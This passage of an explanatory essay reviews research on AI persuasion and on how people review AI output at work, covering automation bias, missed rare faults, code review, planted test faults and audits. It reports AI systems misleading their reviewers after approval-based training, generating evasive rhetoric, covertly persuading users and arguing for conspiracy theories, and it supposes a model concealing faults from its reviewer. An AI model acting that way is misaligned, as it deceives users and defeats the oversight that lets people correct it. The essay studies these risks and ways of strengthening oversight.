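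| What she does | A needless detour wastes 10 minutes | A needless detour wastes 100 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Phones the friend | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Follows the chatbot | 3.5 | −3.25 |
| Asks the chatbot, and phones only if it says the flood is real | 3.25 | 3.25 |

When little is at stake, someone with a question does better to ask a fallible chatbot than a reliable friend, because the chatbot is quicker. When a mistake would make them miss a flight, they do best to ask the chatbot first and then confirm its answer. So it isn't alarming in itself that people rarely click on sources, but it would be if they clicked no more often when the stakes were high.

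An experiment could test whether people use a chatbot as a convenient first check or have moved their trust to it. It would vary how much people lose by being wrong and how often the chatbot errs, and record whether they open sources. People using it as a first check should look further when the stakes or the errors increase, while those who have moved their trust should hardly change their behaviour. Some of Møller and colleagues' participants began to check a misleading assistant but most did not, so the result fell between these predictions.

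Testing whether chatbots keep people willing to check would take longer. Researchers could give a random half of a large group access to a chatbot for several months and record every claim that anyone in either half looked up, by any method. If easier checking leads people to check more, the half with the chatbot should look up more claims. If the chatbot only replaces other ways of checking, both halves should look up about the same number, but the chatbot users should open fewer sources. Taking the chatbot away at the end would show whether its users go back to searching for themselves.

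## How persuasive AI is, and whether suspicion protects people

Most people who ask a chatbot about a claim expect it to try to answer accurately. But the same systems will argue for one side if a developer or a political campaign tells them to, and then distrust could be useful. If suspicion protects people from persuasion, that would partly make up for the true information they reject when they doubt everything.

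### What one conversation does

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test, which involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The average persuasive conversation shifted opinion by 9.4 points relative to a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of settings would shift it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start.

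Bigger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Training a model to persuade could have a larger effect. The researchers built a second model to predict how much each of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind, then sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of open-source models. It raised one small model from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model, but it added less than a point to commercial models on average.

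The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. The most effective of eight strategies, telling the model to supply facts and evidence, moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion.

Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. An earlier experiment had seemed to show a much larger benefit. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, and gave some opponents details such as the participant's age, gender and politics. GPT-4 with these details was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4% of the time, excluding cases where the two were equally persuasive. But Salvi and colleagues' *Author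 Correction* (2026) fixed a calculation error, and the difference between GPT-4 with and without the details was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.07).

GPT-4's opponents in those debates were ordinary people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against skilled persuaders who could win up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues and researched them in advance.

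| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

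The AI also increased donations. Given a £1 bonus, people who had talked with it gave about 21 pence more to Save the Children than a control group did, compared with an increase of about 7 pence for the canvassers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) similarly reports sizeable effects on political behaviour.

Most of the change in opinion fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

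### More persuasive, less accurate

In the 2025 experiments, an AI fact-checker whose ratings closely matched those of professionals judged 81% of the models' claims accurate. But the settings that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive settings, models made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% were inaccurate, compared with averages of about 6 claims and 16% across all settings.

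Falsehood itself does not seem to persuade people. When the researchers told a large model to make information up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims, since a model that needs 20 of them may run out of accurate ones.

Participants hardly noticed the errors. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were as closely linked as true ones to participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

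### Seconds to state, minutes to check

Participants in the 2026 experiments had little chance of checking what the AI told them. It made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation, or roughly one every 50 words. If each claim took three minutes to check, checking them all would take 111 minutes, compared with eight minutes to read the conversation.

A reader can find out whether a source is careless without checking every claim. Suppose a careless source makes 37 claims and 11 are false, close to the 30% that were false in the most persuasive settings, while a careful source makes 37 claims and one is false. The table shows the chance of finding at least one false claim in a random sample of each source's claims.

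| Claims checked | Time | Careless source | Careful source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 minutes | 30% | 3% |
| 3 | 9 minutes | 67% | 8% |
| 5 | 15 minutes | 85% | 14% |
| 37 | 111 minutes | 100% | 100% |

A reader who starts out thinking the two kinds of source are equally likely, then finds a false claim among the five they check, should put the chance that the source is careless at about 86%. They can then discount the other 32 claims without checking them. But the checking takes 15 minutes, nearly twice as long as the reading, and few people would spend that on a policy they cannot affect. The calculation also assumes that checks give the right answer, and web searches about new claims often do not.

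Checking individual claims doesn't help against a misleading selection of true facts. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o to argue for conspiracy theories using only accurate statements. Only about 6% of its claims were clearly false, so a person who checked five of them would usually find nothing wrong. Yet it raised belief by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale, apparently by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out context.

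### Labels and warnings

Telling people that AI wrote a message might make them wary of it, even if they can't check its claims. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested such a label on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant read an AI-written argument about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. The argument was labeled as written by an expert AI model, labeled as written by a human policy expert, or left unlabeled.

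The messages moved opinion by 9.7 points on average, and the AI label changed that by 0.1 points compared with no label, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points. Almost everyone who saw the AI label believed it. The word "expert" may have offset some distrust, and few people hold firm views on the policies tested. Some earlier studies found that AI labels carried a penalty. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label credited them to AI, though people can call an argument weak and still be moved by it.

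The label may fail because people can't tell from it what the AI is trying to do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this with 1,500 British adults, who each talked with a campaign's chatbot about one of 60 policies. The chatbot shifted opinion by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated. The shift was 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the label and also the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim.

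Nearly everyone in all three groups knew they were talking to a chatbot, so the label gave them no new information. Those who saw the instructions argued back more, though they did not leave the conversation sooner. This fits Levine's theory, since people have reason to doubt a speaker that seems to have a motive to deceive, but not one that is merely a machine.

A general warning may work almost as well. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,208 Americans, some of whom were told that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. The warning cut the AI's effect on people's opinions by about half, and also telling them which side the AI would argue for made no clear difference. Trust in generative AI did not fall significantly, so people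 can become warier of a persuader without becoming more distrustful in general.

The warnings may have reduced the shift by less than half. They reduced it by about 2.1 points, while the average shift without a warning was 8.4 points. The two averages weight the experiments differently, so the true reduction could be closer to a quarter or to a half.

Warnings can also fail when people do not connect them with what the chatbot is doing. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), researchers warned some shoppers that a chatbot would promote certain products, and labelled those products "Sponsored". These shoppers still did not seem to recognise the chatbot's arguments as persuasion. The researchers suggest that people noticed the label but did not use it when judging its recommendations. Labels and warnings could also lose their effect once people see them every day, as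 cookie notices have.

### The same method corrects false beliefs

AI can also persuade people to give up false beliefs, which makes suspicion of it a less useful protection. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations in which an AI presented evidence against a conspiracy theory reduced belief in it, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Other researchers have since found similar immediate effects. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 955 people in which confidence fell by 10 points for conspiracy theories and by 5 points for other poorly supported beliefs. Describing the AI as an expert rather than as an AI made no difference.

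Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested whether AI is better at correcting conspiracy beliefs than at spreading them. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The standard version of GPT-4o had similar effects. Participants rated the AI's arguments as stronger, and their trust in AI rose more, when it argued for the theory.

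Truth had some advantages. Arguments against a conspiracy theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for arguments in favour. When told to use only accurate statements, the AI became roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but stayed about as effective at correcting them. One newer model, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theory even when told to argue for it, while three rival models mostly complied. How well AI misleads people therefore depends partly on what its developers allow.

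People who distrust AI also resist its corrections. Across the four experiments, people who reported more trust in AI changed their views more, in both directions, although frequent AI users changed theirs less. These are associations, but DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested the effect of suspicion experimentally in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. ChatGPT talked to 2,144 Americans about an economic belief that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants, randomly chosen, first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources that sided with the opposing party.

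The strongest version of this message reduced the correction by 28%. Of the people who read it, 22% abandoned the mistaken belief, compared with 34% of those who didn't. Those who read it also argued back more, as did the people who saw the chatbot's instructions in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. Both groups would have looked like careful skeptics, but among those who read the message, arguing back helped preserve a mistaken belief.

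### When nobody has to listen

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to read a message or hold a conversation. Outside a study, people can ignore political arguments, and most do. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot and gave it to 3,160 registered voters in three American states. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income.

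The eight weeks moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single conversation. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, those effects would shift support by about 1 and 21 percentage points respectively. The chatbot made its case in only 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people never heard it, even though the researchers had added features to steer talk towards the economy. Those who did hear it moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations, probably because a passing mention is much weaker than a sustained argument.

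A chatbot may have even less effect when it is not instructed to persuade. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) detected no persuasive effect when models discussed policy without such instructions.

Suspicion could reduce this exposure further. Users of the covertly persuasive chatbot were slightly more likely to say that it seemed biased and was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company whose chatbot persuaded more forcefully would probably lose more users. But the people DiGiuseppe and Robison had made suspicious were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again, so they would avoid corrections as well as manipulation.

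### Is a distrustful public harder to persuade?

People are harder to persuade when they know that a particular chatbot is arguing for a side. Two separate teams found this in 2026, in Britain and the United States, across dozens of political issues. The protection is only partial, since the views of people who had read the chatbot's instructions still moved by 6.3 points. Researchers have tested this protection only minutes after the warning.

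General distrust applies to corrections as well as to false claims. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' first experiment, the AI raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points. The researchers then told participants that it had misled them, and its false claims were rebutted in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. If distrust halved both changes, people would be less misled at first but would end up only about 3 points less convinced than at the start, instead of nearly 6. If it halved only the effect of the correction, they would end up 4 points more convinced.

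The second case is more worrying, because people rarely distrust everything equally. Russians and Ukrainians who distrusted every outlet still believed acquaintances or people who seemed ordinary. Someone who seemed ordinary and had no apparent motive might therefore persuade such an audience more easily than a newspaper would. A generally distrustful public is probably harder to correct, and harder to persuade openly, but not clearly harder to fool. That last judgement is tentative, because no experiment has made people distrustful of sources in general and then compared how much true and false arguments persuaded them.

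## People who review AI output at work

Someone whose job is to approve an AI system's work has to decide whether each piece is right, while a person who distrusts a chatbot's political argument can close the window. These reviewers provide oversight, which means they examine what an AI system says or does and have the power to correct or reject it. They have to read the output, find faults that may be rare, and turn work down even when colleagues are waiting for it.

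Reviewers have some advantages over people scrolling through a feed. An employer pays for their time, they usually know the subject, and they may have to answer for a mistake they approved. But they can't skip most of what they receive, and AI has greatly increased the amount. They also learn less from how the work looks. Developers train AI systems to produce work that people and automatic tests accept, so faulty work can look much like good work.

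### Accepting the machine's answer

People who work with automated systems sometimes accept the machine's answer and discount evidence against it, a tendency known as automation bias. They may follow wrong advice, or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, as *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains. Researchers knew of both errors from older systems, such as those in aviation. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey attributed the errors to how people divide limited attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes a classic experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1996), which found that people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less of the bias.

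The bias persists with newer AI, but people don't accept its answers blindly. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians questions about skin disease. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 of their own mistakes and abandoned 23 right answers.

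In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to. These physicians had looked at the evidence, and it misled them. However, the numbers are small, and the questions where a source seemed to support the wrong answer may have been harder.

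*Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely on AI less when they have to decide before seeing its answer. But many physicians in a study by Chanda and colleagues gave up correct answers even after deciding first. So did some of the specialists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), they dropped a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one, and in 29 they replaced a wrong judgement with the AI's correct one. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Showing people the AI's reasons may not help much either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate even when it came with visual explanations.

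Some apparent automation bias may be due to people having no reason to check. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used online workers who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answer. Studies of experts doing something close to their real job found little or no bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work.

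### Why reliable output goes unchecked

In the simple theory of checking, trusting an item is better than checking it when the chance that it is sound exceeds 1 − c/D. Suppose a careful review of a change to a company's software takes 30 minutes (c), and a fault that gets through loses the company 50 hours (D = 3,000 minutes). The company should want careful reviews unless more than 99% of changes are sound. But the reviewer may bear only a tenth of the loss, perhaps by having to help with the repair. D is then 300 minutes for the reviewer, who is better off trusting changes once more than 90% of them are sound.

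If 95% of changes are sound, a careful review takes the reviewer 30 minutes and saves them only 15 on average, but it saves the company 150. The reviewer therefore has an incentive to skip a review that the company would want. A reviewer who approves the change after a glance may still care about the truth and believe that checking works.

If AI improves until 99.5% of changes are sound, a careful review saves even the company only 15 minutes, so it should stop carefully reviewing ordinary changes. It should still carefully review changes to systems such as payments, where a fault might lose the company 1,000 hours, until more than 99.95% are sound. Less checking is therefore sometimes the right response to better AI, if people can tell which changes could do serious damage.

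These limits assume that a careful review finds every fault. If it finds only a share η of them, the limit falls to 1 − c/(ηD). A reviewer who finds seven faults in ten has reason to check only while fewer than about 86% of changes are sound. People also tend to find a smaller share of faults as faults become rarer.

### Rare faults are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people found about 93% of targets when half the images contained one, but only 70% when 1% did, according to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*. Specialists also showed the effect in a study described in *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. They missed 30% of cancers during normal clinical work, but only 12% of the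 same cancers in a set of cases where cancer was common. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* did not find the effect, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

People who label data for training AI can also miss rare cases. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells.

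Taking a majority vote did not help. If each of three people independently has a chance p of recognising a cancerous cell, the majority gets it right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three people each judge correctly 70% of the time, independently of one another, their majority vote is correct 78% of the time, so voting helps. At the students' average of 48.9%, the majority is correct 48.4% of the time, slightly worse than asking one person. In the experiment, a larger group also missed more of the rare cells. A company that requires two approvals for each change may get less protection than it expects if both reviewers assume that nothing is wrong.

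### Work made to win approval

Reviewers would face a harder task if training taught AI systems to hide their faults. Many developers have people rate a model's answers, then train the model to give more of the kind they rate highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this training affected evaluators' judgement. In one task, evaluators had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. In the other, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked.

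| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings specific to the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preference ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators tried just as hard after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But their checks became less effective. For example, some faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

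Later work casts doubt on how often ordinary training has this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the earlier study's code and found that the program scoring the answers was never given the passage. The model was given so little of it that it lacked the information to answer 86–88% of the questions. It could hardly learn to answer correctly, so it learned to sound convincing. When they gave the full text to both the model and the scoring program, and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained approval at the expense of accuracy.

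Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups, and without human evaluators. They agree that training on approval can reward misleading people, and say this has happened in products trained on users' reactions. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* is therefore decent evidence that a model trained on a poor signal can fool a careful reviewer, but weak evidence that standard training produces such models.

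*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training a model on feedback made evaluators more satisfied with its answers, but also increased empty rhetoric, evasive wording, unverified claims, and true but misleading statements. Reviewers would have more to check in such answers, though the result does not show that they would miss more errors.

### When the amount of code doubled

Software companies keep good records of review. A colleague usually reads each change before it becomes part of a program, and can comment, ask for corrections or reject it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, accepted changes per developer had roughly doubled. Total proposed changes had grown to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of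 reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times.

| Share of proposed changes | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person wrote comments on it | 39% | 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An AI system reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved about twice as many without comment. We would expect this pattern from people who are short of time. If they had concluded that checking was futile, the number of careful checks should have fallen too. Reviewers still checked AI-written changes. Changes marked as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to review than similar changes by the same author.

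The share of changes that only undid an earlier one fell slightly. That rules out a flood of changes so bad that the company had to withdraw them, but the share would not reflect every decline in review. A faulty change is undone only if somebody notices the fault, traces it to that change, and chooses not to patch it instead.

Suppose 30 of every 1,000 changes contain a serious fault. Careful reviewers catch 18 and miss 12, and the company reverts 3 of those 12 and patches the rest. Hasty reviewers catch 6 and miss 24. If AI has made patching so quick that the company now reverts only one in eight of the faulty changes that get through, it still reverts 3, although reviewers missed twice as many.

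At the level of AI use reached by April 2026, developers at He and colleagues' company made 2.6 times as many bug fixes as they would have without AI, and 1.8 times as many changes of all kinds. He and colleagues can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature, which is mildly reassuring. But someone else might have fixed any faults in the change, or nobody might have found them yet. Reverts also miss code that works but that nobody understands well enough to change safely.

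In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Compared with before AI-assisted coding, 47% said they now more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19% said they did so less often. More agreed than disagreed that review left them mentally drained (56% to 24%) and that they had less patience for it (53% to 19%). Only about 9% of the developers invited took part, so these shares may not hold for the whole company.

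People who review less thoroughly than they would like still care about the result. One interviewee came closer to giving up, describing a moment when "a switch flipped" and they lost the patience to read line by line. Another reviewer could no longer save effort by trusting good colleagues, because even a reliable author might have submitted code they had barely read. In the theory's terms, reviewers had lost an easy way to estimate how likely a change was to be sound.

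Reviewers in public AI projects also comment less than they used to. Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the rest. People still reviewed about 80% of changes without signs of AI use, but the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with them. For accounts that submitted hundreds of changes in a quarter, people reviewed less than 30%. Comments per line are a rough measure of attention, because longer changes could attract fewer comments per line from equally careful readers. Some changes without signs of AI use probably involved AI too.

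Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised, corrected course and approved the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all of that without understanding the result. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote that human researchers were losing "the ability and the will" to take true ownership of such work, and that he barely looked at raw code. The loss of will resembles what the strong claim predicts, but Selsam attributes it to growing dependence on the models, not to distrust of them.

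### Planting faults for reviewers to find

Employers can give reviewers more reason to check by planting errors that the employer can locate. Airports in many countries already do this with baggage screeners. Software inserts the image of a gun or explosive into a scan of a real bag, tells the screener afterwards that it was a test, and records the result. In the United States, screeners whose monthly score is too low must retrain, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026).

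Six planted faults could be enough to make careful review worthwhile for the reviewer who loses 300 minutes per missed fault. If 100 changes contain five real faults, a reviewer who accepts them all loses an average of 15 minutes per change. Adding six changes with one planted fault each, and the same penalty for a missed fault, raises that average to about 31 minutes, just over the 30 minutes a careful review takes.

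Planted targets also help people search. In an experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students searched for a letter T that appeared in one display in ten. They found more of these rare Ts, without more false alarms, when the experiment included extra displays in which a T was common and showed them afterwards where it was. They also searched slightly longer before deciding that there was no T. But in a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets were of the same kind. Planted software faults will therefore mostly help reviewers find faults that somebody already knows to look for, and a new model might make different ones.

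*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to improve searches for rare targets, including making people respond more slowly and adding a second searcher. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, but they also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did no better than having two people screen each image.

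Cases with known answers can also correct reviewers' judgements afterwards. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform, where a fifth of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. Raising the share of cancerous cells among the test images from 20% to 50% reduced misses but increased false alarms. The researchers also tried keeping the share at 20%, asking people how likely each cell was to be cancerous, and using the test images to correct for their tendency to guess too low. With this method, groups of nine missed about 9% of the cancerous cells, compared with 28% when they voted yes or no. The correction needs many judgements of similar items, which a reviewer of varied code rarely makes.

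### Spot checks with consequences

Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which independent auditors choose a piece of AI research and question the people responsible, much as examiners question a doctoral student. Those people must explain the work without help from AI. If they can't, the company stops releasing anything that depends on the work until they can. Repeated failures suspend the whole unit's right to release. This raises D for the team, although the proposal protects individuals from punishment.

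Auditors can sample because they are looking for a general loss of understanding. If a share f of projects would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| Share of projects that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

If only one project in 1,000 is dangerous, 17 random audits have a 1.7% chance of picking it. People can also understand how a program works and still overlook a fault in it. No company has tried these audits yet, though Mosier and colleagues' result on accountability suggests that people would verify more if they expected one. The consequences may have to be heavier for rare faults than for common ones. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards improved people's detection of rare targets, but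 how often a target appeared still had the stronger effect.

### Letting a second model review first

A second AI system can make checking easier by pointing to the lines that look wrong. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 78% of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% thought it had made them faster. Yet people who used it found it no easier to keep up with the volume of changes, perhaps because those with the most to review were the most likely to use AI. Respondents found AI more helpful when their employer gave them time and resources for review, and when authors had to do more of the checking before submitting a change.

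Suppose a second model catches four of the five faults in 100 changes. Only one fault remains among the other 96, so a careful review would take the reviewer 30 minutes and save just three on average. The reviewer will probably stop doing careful reviews. The company may still be better off. If the reviewer used to catch three of the five faults, the number getting through has fallen from two to one.

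When a second model checks the first, both may miss the same errors if they learned from similar data, just as news outlets that copy one another repeat the same mistakes. A model that deliberately concealed something from its reviewer would be more dangerous, because the person best placed to notice would have stopped checking.

### Proofs that a computer can check

The effort of checking can fall most in mathematics. In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The hypothesis was that solving 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. People can therefore know that the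 conclusion follows without trusting the AI or reading the proof.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it does, for instance that it defines 3-SAT and running time in the usual way. The statement is usually far shorter than the proof, so a reviewer can give it full attention. A verified proof also may not explain why the result is true. Fortnow reports that in this case researchers posted simpler proofs within days, which presumably made the result easier to understand.

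Proofs can show that software meets its specification, but somebody has to write a specification that covers everything users need. Newman and colleagues interviewed a developer who described an AI-written fix to an email program. The fix solved the reported problem but would have damaged the way people normally viewed their mail, and the team noticed only after accepting it. A proof that the fix solved the reported problem would not have revealed this damage.
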